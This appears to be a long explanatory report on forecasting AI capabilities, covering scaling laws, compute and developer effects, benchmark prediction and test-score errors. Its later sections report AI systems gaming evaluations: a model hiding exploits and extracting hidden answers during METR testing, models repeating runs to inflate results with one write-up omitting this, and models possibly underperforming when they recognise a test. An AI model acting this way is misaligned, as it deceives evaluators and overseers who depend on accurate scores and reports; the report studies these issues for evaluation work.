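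The same researchers tried replacing compute as the predictor with the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution. The fitted curve hardly changed even when they used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, although the forecasts were no more accurate overall. An evaluator can measure this probability even when the model never solves the problem, so it might help with the hard tasks OpenAI had to leave out. But for a model that does not exist yet, the evaluator would first have to forecast this probability.

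Hu and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on the training histories of other models. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run, with an average error of 1.99 points. The S-shaped law's error was 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network's range for the middle 80% of outcomes contained the actual result 77.6% of the time, so its stated uncertainty was about right. Because the forecast is made partway through a run, a developer could use it to prepare tests, but it comes too late for safeguards that take eight months.

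In a 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues returned to loss and examined how small the experiments can be. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They could not see any law when they tried only four or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. It appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so if a researcher tunes them carelessly, the results reflect unlucky settings as well as size. This may explain some earlier reports of irregular scaling.

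Even well-tuned small models could not support a long extrapolation. Curves fitted to repeated samples of runs agreed near the data but had very different values of *E*. In an invented example, one curve is 1.5 + 2·*C*<sup>−0.15</sup> and another is 3.5·*C*<sup>−0.073</sup>, which has no irreducible loss (*E* = 0). The two never differ by more than 0.05 as compute rises from 1 unit to 100, but at a million units the first gives a loss of 1.75 and the second 1.28.

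| Study | What it predicts | Data for the fit | Distance to the target | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss and coding pass rate | Undisclosed smaller models | 10,000 times the compute for loss, 1,000 for coding | Small, but no figure published |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pass rate on maths problems | Pythia models below the target | Reliable up to about 100 times the compute | About 10% of the negative log pass rate |
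| Hu and colleagues | Accuracy on 66 tasks | First 20% of the same run | Up to 5 times the compute | 2.0 points |
| Lourie and colleagues | Loss | 4 to 34 million parameters | 8 times the parameters, roughly 60 times the compute | Small after heavy tuning |

These results conflict with the 39% less than they seem to. The two studies with errors of about 2 points extrapolated by a factor of only five to seven. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, and found that fits were fragile until compute passed a threshold that varied by task. Their law describes how an ability grows after it has appeared, but is little help in predicting when it will first appear, which was the subject of the emergence dispute.

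The company in the first section's example had tripled its compute, which is well within the direct law's range. If its models already solved some of the software-exploitation tasks and it kept the same training recipe, it could reasonably expect a useful forecast of the next model's score. If they solved none, it would have no curve to extrapolate.

### When the recipe changes

These fits all assume that the large model will resemble the small ones. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, the law still worked for general knowledge, but scores on maths and code fell to chance. A fitted limit can also reflect the training recipe rather than the task. Taken literally, the Pythia curve for a single attempt levels off at a pass rate of about 14% on GSM8K, however much compute a developer adds. GPT-4 scored 92%, but its training was different and included some of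 the benchmark's practice problems.

Applying a formula to other developers' models is riskier still. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and tested it on five other models. Most errors were near or below 5 points, but a small Google model scored 26 points higher than predicted on common-sense reasoning.

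Much of the recent change in recipes comes after pretraining, in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits this stage better than a power law:

*R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C*<sub>mid</sub>*/C)*<sup>B</sup>*)*

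Here *R* is the pass rate, *R₀* is its starting value, *A* is its ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* is the curve's steepness. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The actual results followed the extended curve closely.

Early results can mislead because methods have different ceilings. Suppose two methods start from zero, both with *B* at 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of it after one unit of compute, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and needs three units to reach half of its own. After one unit the first leads by 25% to 15%, but after 30 units the second leads by 55% to 48%. In the actual experiments, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a forecaster using the old curve would have treated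 52% as the limit.

Doubling the compute is also a small step by current standards. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. Newer work suggests that forecasters may be able to link pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretraining loss strongly predicts a model's performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss also predicts the performance ceiling, but only runs with tiny models of 20 million parameters had enough data to show this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined released models and found that pretraining compute predicts the best score attainable after such further training much better than it predicts the score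 beforehand.

Performance also depends on how much compute a model uses to answer. Krajewski and colleagues modelled the chance of solving a coding problem in at least one of *k* attempts, and found that extra attempts help more when a model has had more training. Their forecasts for larger models and more attempts were off by 2.8 points on average. A forecast based on single attempts would therefore understate what an attacker could do with many attempts, and by more for each new generation of models. The formula covers repeated independent attempts, and models that reason at length before giving a single answer may follow a different formula.

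### What outsiders can see

Usually only the developer has the data for these forecasts. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a public family of models with enough sizes, saved checkpoints and known amounts of training data, they found only Pythia. The largest runs in Apple's public study used about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter model in the first section's example would need 150 times as much.

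An evaluator could still use a company's forecasts without seeing the training recipe. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped that others would do the same. If a company gave an evaluator a predicted score before each run, the evaluator could compare it with the test result and learn over several models how far to trust the company's forecasts. Once the forecasts had a good record, a score far below the forecast would be a stronger reason to retest a model than a score that was low compared with its predecessors.

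## What compute, developer and earlier scores explain across released models

An assessor comparing released models from several companies can't hold the training recipe fixed, as a developer can when forecasting from its own small models. The released models differ in data, methods and staff as well as compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used statistics to separate these influences. They compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

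### Dividing up the differences in scores

The researchers rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero, then fitted this equation:

*ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model*

The left side is the log-odds of the rescaled score *y*, and *C* is training compute. The period term raises or lowers the scores of all models released around the same time, so it captures progress shared across the field. The developer term raises or lowers the scores of all models from one company, and the model term is the remainder.

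The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. That raises a score from 10% to about 20%, or from 50% to about 69%. The company in the first section, which tripled its compute, could expect its score to rise from 50% to 59%. The slope has a standard error of 0.19, so a tenfold increase in compute could plausibly raise a score of 50% to anywhere between 60% and 76%.

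Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation in log-odds. Their contributions overlap because newer models also tend to be larger, and the factor added to a regression first gets credit for any overlap. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding them.

| Factor | Share of variation across all 809 models |
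|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Progress shared by the field | About 7% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Individual model | 47% |

Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the individual model's falls to 36%.

The share for individual models is large partly because many of them have the same base model. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the scores, 770 models derive from 211 base models. Versions of the same base model have nearly the same compute in the data, so compute can't explain why one scores higher than another. Any errors in the compute estimates are also counted in this share.

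But models from the same major developer also differ a great deal. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That is a difference of 1.6 orders of magnitude in compute, or 1.3 in log-odds. If a typical model from that developer scored 50%, then with equal compute the efficient model would score about 65% and the inefficient one about 35%.

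### Why compute matters more at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is compatible with compute's one-third share across all models, because the frontier figure concerns the level that the best models reached, while the one-third share concerns the differences among all the models.

The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a rescaled score of 30%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 85%. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, which added 2.9 in log-odds in the regression. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. The total is 2.5, which differs slightly from the sum of these terms because of rounding.

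The 95th percentile of compute in the data is 1,321 times the 5th, but two models picked at random typically differ by a factor of about 12, if the logarithm of compute follows a bell curve. That difference corresponds to only 0.8 in log-odds, and differences between developers and individual models can easily outweigh it.

The percentages at the frontier depend on the starting point for counting compute. The published shares, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, match the regression's coefficients if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it starts at Llama 2 70B instead, compute explains more than the whole improvement. The result also depends on using one slope for models of all sizes. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope is only 0.47, which would attribute 1.7 of the 2.5 to compute. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's estimate. Compute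 is still the largest contributor under any of these assumptions, but "80 to 90%" is too precise.

That figure is also unsuitable for ranking today's leading models, because compute varies far less among leading companies at any one time than it did at the frontier over those two years. A threefold compute advantage corresponds to a difference of 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 1.3 between an efficient and an inefficient model from the same developer. Because the range is again restricted, compute is a poor guide to which of several rich companies will have the best model this year, even though it is a good guide to how far the frontier will move if budgets grow a thousandfold.

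### What the developer's name adds

The developer term is the nearest available measure of a team's quality. Dividing it by the slope gives a compute factor, which is how much more compute a typical small developer would need to match the company's results. The ranges below are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and they ignore uncertainty in the slope.

| Developer | Compute factor | Plausible range |
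|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies a safety assessor would most want to know about, are so wide that these developers' factors are practically unknown. All their models in the data are large, so the regression can hardly separate a developer's efficiency from a steeper return on compute.

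The developer term combines staff skill with anything else that helps all of a company's models, such as better data or a stronger model to learn from, so Microsoft's high factor doesn't mean that it had the best researchers. Its Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also cites DistilBERT, an early small model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Leaving out the compute used for the larger model would make DistilBERT's developer look more than 30 times as efficient.

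Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also helps much more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports results for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scores 97% on a set of maths problems and 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scores 93% on the maths problems but only 49% on GPQA. A developer that distils for maths, or tunes its models to a popular benchmark, will look efficient on those tests but ordinary on others.

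When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult maths problems, the spread in efficiency between models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. The ranking of the leading companies' newer models also varies by subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. A developer effect estimated on one subject may therefore not apply to another.

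The developer effect also differs from the measure of the team in the studies of start-up investors, who judged founders before there were results. It comes entirely from past test scores, so it exists only for companies that have already released models, and it is as much a measure of performance as a sign of potential.

### DeepSeek and Meta as tests

Predictions based on compute and a developer's record can be badly wrong, as DeepSeek's models of early 2025 show. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. R1 still nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks. R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek V3, which scored 73% on the rescaled MMLU-Pro. The regression would predict about 33% for V3, given Epoch AI's compute figure, DeepSeek's average efficiency and V3's release date.

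Mertens and colleagues assigned V3 about 16 times as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for R1, probably because they multiplied by all of the model's 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for each token. Even with their figure, the regression predicts only 56%. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, so its factor of 2.3 is probably too low.

DeepSeek's success suggests that a good team can make up for some missing compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, credits DeepSeek's researchers with new methods that show "great research taste". But common outside signs of talent, such as pay, would not have identified them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living. DeepSeek also benefited from following other developers. After o1 showed that reasoning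 models worked, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute.

Ho doubts that efficiency can usually close a tenfold gap in compute. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers, and they can copy published methods as easily as their rivals can. The main exception is distillation, which mostly helps whoever is behind, but Ho guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

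By contrast, a forecast based on compute alone would have overrated Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. The model used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, but according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. In 2025 Meta hired many well-known researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The hiring tests the team signal more directly than DeepSeek does, because Meta already had plenty of compute and changed its staff. In April 2026 Ho still considered the outcome an open question.

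One strong model from the new division would not settle whether it has improved on Meta's earlier efficiency, because individual models vary so much. If the 41-fold spread follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.63 orders of magnitude. Even if Meta's earlier efficiency were known exactly, it would take about 18 new models to show reliably that the new team had doubled it, and two to show a tenfold improvement. An assessor who has to decide before the first release can therefore give the new team some weight in the forecast, but should mainly widen the range of outcomes.

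### Predicting new scores from old ones

Once an evaluator can run a model, its scores on standard benchmarks can also be used to predict its score on a new one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built a method on this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They analysed the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families using principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that reproduce most of the differences in a table of scores. One dimension, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised reasoning and a third that emphasised programming brought the total to about 97%.

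They then predicted a model's score *y* on a new task from its positions *S₁*, *S₂* and *S₃* on these dimensions:

*ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃*

Within a family of models trained with the same recipe, each *S* rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but the method assumes that the relationship between ability and performance on the new task is the same for all of them. It can therefore use models whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4.

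Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It accurately predicted several of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from compute were much worse. With two dozen or more models instead of five, an apparent jump became a steep but smooth curve. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models that scored more than 10 points lower. Programming scores were among the most useful inputs. The researchers published their fitted equations in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1-405B.

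In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared several predictors by backtesting them on 38 models and six benchmarks, always fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. When predicting one benchmark, they calculated general ability from the other five.

| What the forecaster knows about the model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| General ability from other benchmarks | 6.8 points |
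| Rating from users who compared its answers with other models' | 8.0 points |
| Training compute | 10.2 points |
| Release date | 14.6 points |

If the errors from other benchmarks and from compute were independent, the precision rule would give the benchmarks 69% of the weight and compute 31%. The errors probably aren't independent, and if they aren't, compute should get less weight than that.

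The ranking of predictors changes when a model can't yet be tested. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted the scores of record-setting models without using any of those models' own results. The best method estimated general ability from the release date and then converted it into a benchmark score, with an error of 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 when the same method started from compute. At the frontier, the release date reflects improving methods as well as the growing budgets that compute reflects. The data included few record-setting models, so a difference of about two points could easily be chance.

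Scores can also predict quite different measures. Ho and colleagues used their combined capability scale to predict METR's time horizons for models they left out of the fit. The scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds ranges to such forecasts. It predicted the scores of ten models from a fit that included smaller models from the same families, and nearly all the actual scores fell within its ranges. The ranges were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories.

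All these methods assume that a new task depends on the same few abilities as the old ones. This assumption is reasonable for another academic exam, but less so for a narrow dangerous capability, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment, which a developer could improve without changing the model's general scores much.

### The best score that compute can buy

A safety assessor often cares more about the best model someone could build with a given amount of compute than about the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and March 2026 to estimate an upper boundary on benchmark scores. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve below which 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should score. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% for following instructions, 56% for MMLU-Pro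 and 54% for difficult maths problems.

The researchers tested whether the boundary held over time by fitting it to one period and checking what share of models from the next exceeded it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. This test is easy to pass, since any share from 0% to 4% would pass and most periods were three months long. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the curve that used compute and 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored it.

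In a longer and more convincing check, the researchers tested 2,400 further models, some of which came out a year after the original data ended. The old boundaries still lay above the best results on most tasks, but not on maths. For models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable maths score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the best MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. So compute limited knowledge more firmly than maths ability. Small models could gain a dangerous capability in the same way if it depends mostly on reasoning. Laws that set duties by training compute, which a later section covers, are weakest against that kind of change.

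Forecasts of the average score are less accurate than the stable boundaries might suggest. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 36 models with 11 architectures and compute spanning five orders of magnitude. A fit to the smaller models predicted the combined benchmark scores of models with up to ten times more compute with an average error of 6 points. This is three times the error Krajewski and colleagues reported when extrapolating a similar distance with a fixed recipe.

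Individual tasks were harder to predict. Errors were under 10 points for more than half of them but far larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. As with forecasts from a developer's own small models, Epoch AI could not predict a steep rise far ahead when all the models were still scoring poorly.

### Reasoning models and undisclosed compute

The main dataset ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute those models used while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, the overall division between compute, developer and model did not change. Compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, though its share fell.

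Training compute was a misleading signal for GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. It scored 0.56 higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, about a year of normal frontier progress. According to Epoch AI, new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI focused on the later training of a smaller model because scaling up that training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. Epoch AI expected compute to grow again once companies had scaled up the new techniques, so the signal may have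 been misleading only temporarily.

Newer studies that include this later training find faster gains in efficiency. In Mertens and colleagues' data, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year, and all of that gain came before the middle of 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the lowest compute with which any model had reached each level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and 60-fold by another.

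A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with far less compute, even without a great advance in the field. This objection weakens the 60× figure as a measure of progress in methods, but it matters less to an assessor who wants to know how soon a poorer developer could match an existing model.

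Anson Ho's personal best guess, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Ho suspected that better data contributed more than better algorithms. At that rate, a developer whose compute stayed fixed would improve as much each year as if it had ten times the compute. By the regression's slope, a score of 50% would rise to 69% in a year. The range is so wide partly because most estimates assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which the developer effects contradict. Ho cites an argument that this assumption could have made the growth rate in an earlier paper, which Ho co-wrote, up to nine times too high.

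Outsiders also lack compute figures for many of the best models. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) had to leave out o1 and many other top performers for this reason. Company spending is a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. This spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so it doesn't show how much compute went into any one model. It is more useful for judging whether a company could afford a much larger training run next year.

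## When test scores miss what a model can do

Assessors can test a model without knowing how much compute went into it, but the score can be wrong in either direction. Weak elicitation, limits on tokens or time, and saturation make a model look less capable than it is. Leaked questions, tuning to benchmarks, cheating and unrealistically tidy tasks make it look more capable. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix these errors, so assessors need some idea of how large each one can be.

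### What better tools and longer runs can add

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools and picking the best of several answers. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, a fivefold increase raises a score of 50% to about 63%, and a twentyfold increase raises it to 74%. Those figures describe the models and methods of 2023. Developers have since built many of these techniques into training, which may leave evaluators less to add.

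A more recent comparison found smaller effects. METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models through both on the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had statistically significant differences in their scores, so the rise for Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. When METR ran three models on a larger set of tasks, the two systems gave almost the same horizons. But both systems were ordinary set-ups, so the comparison can't show how much a determined attacker could gain from months of work on one model's tools.

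Limits on each run can also lower a score. METR stops runs at a maximum number of tokens and a maximum time, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Suppose a model would solve 60% of 20-hour tasks with no limit, but a third of those successes need more tokens than the evaluator allows. The model scores 40%, and its 50% horizon appears to be shorter than 20 hours when it is actually longer. The error grows with the length of the task, so it is largest for the most capable models. An evaluator can check for this error by raising the limit and seeing whether the score rises. Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, and a higher limit would not reveal that.

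### Why a few long tasks give such wide ranges

METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with the 228 tasks it was using in May 2026. Only 31 of those tasks were eight hours or longer, and none was over 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs tasks near that length and longer, including some the model fails. Suppose a model solves five out of ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. The standard error on its success rate is 16 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 34% or 66%. If *β* is 0.7 in the time-horizon formula, those rates correspond to horizons of about 6 and 41 hours. With 40 tasks and the same 50% success rate, the range would be 10 to 25 hours. If the model solved all ten tasks, the evaluator couldn't put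 an upper limit on its horizon from those results.

Real time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than three and a half doublings. Adding longer tasks can narrow this range. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

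When a model is near the limit of the test, the curve-fitting can also lower its score when its results improve. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. With more long tasks in the test, the easy ones would have less influence on that point.

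Errors in the task lengths probably make the best models look too capable, the opposite of saturation's effect. About 80% of METR's estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true figure. Tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be shorter than estimated, for the same reason that top scorers tend to do worse on a retest. When METR tried to correct for this, the leading models' horizons fell by around 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

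Saturation hides ability and also makes the number depend on a handful of tasks and on the choice of curve, so an assessor who combines that number with a forecast should give it less weight.

### Leaked questions and selective reporting

Contamination occurs when a model sees benchmark questions or answers during training, so it can recall a solution instead of working one out. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and flaws in test design had made SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of the best coding models. The benchmark gives models real problems from open-source software projects and checks their code with the projects' own tests.

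Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on public and private questions. About 15% of METR's tasks were public. Removing them usually changed a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of problem. The comparison can't show whether contamination or skill explains the drop, but it shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon.

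A developer can inflate scores even if no test questions have leaked. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research showing that selective reporting by companies distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. This is another example of the winner's curse. If a company tries ten equally good versions of a model on a test with a standard error of 4 points and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 6 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen version on new questions will remove most of this error.

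### One model with three time horizons

Cheating caused a much larger error in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up.

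| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three ways to score a run in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such runs out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

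METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks. Using the trend to interpret the test was reasonable when the results could support anything from 11 hours to more than 270. But an evaluator who uses the trend to dismiss surprisingly high readings would also dismiss the first sign of a real jump. The other benchmark scores gave METR a partial check against this, although they came from the developer.

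The cheating was also informative for anyone assessing whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, because the model found and exploited flaws in its own test.

### When code passes the tests but isn't usable

Most benchmarks rely on automatic scoring, which favours tasks with a clear right answer. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a reviewer's judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code for each task without seeing the human developer's tests. Its code passed all of those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

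METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, and none was ready to add to the project. Four had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that submissions like these would take a person 26 minutes to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for people to do the original tasks. The agent had therefore done a good deal of useful work, but a human developer would have to fix it before the projects could use it.

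METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026. The Decoder reports that four experienced developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. Many of the rejected contributions failed to fix the underlying problem, so style alone does not explain the rejections. The two studies' results differ less than "none" and "half" suggest. If half of all passing submissions were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. The studies also used different projects.

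The review method is also biased against the agents, because a human developer whose code is rejected usually gets comments and tries again, but the agents in the larger study could not, as daily.dev notes in its summary. Better elicitation might therefore close some of the gap. The models in the 2025 study are also old now, although newer ones still fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

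How much this matters for safety depends on the danger. Employers need code that colleagues can maintain for years, but an exploit only has to work once and needs no documentation, so the automatic score may be closer to the truth than the reviewer's for cyberattacks. The reviewer's score is the better guide for dangers that depend on long, open-ended work, such as AI systems taking over AI research.

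### Epoch AI's test of AI research

Epoch AI tested that ability directly in an evaluation called InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked them to invent a better one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

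On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But Sol's method slowed training down, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. This is like publishing only the best of ten versions, and both models' reasoning included the fact that it would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. An evaluator who relied on the write-ups would have concluded that both models had succeeded.

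Any low score could be the result of weak elicitation, but Epoch AI has evidence that partly answers this objection. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not match SDPO. Fable 5 did not match SDPO either when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

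A stronger objection is that SDPO was a success. Human researchers also have many ideas that fail, and an average project with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have produced anything like it. One invention is also a small sample. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar conclusion from a different test. In two case studies, agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who ran the studies concluded that agents can't yet do research this open-ended.

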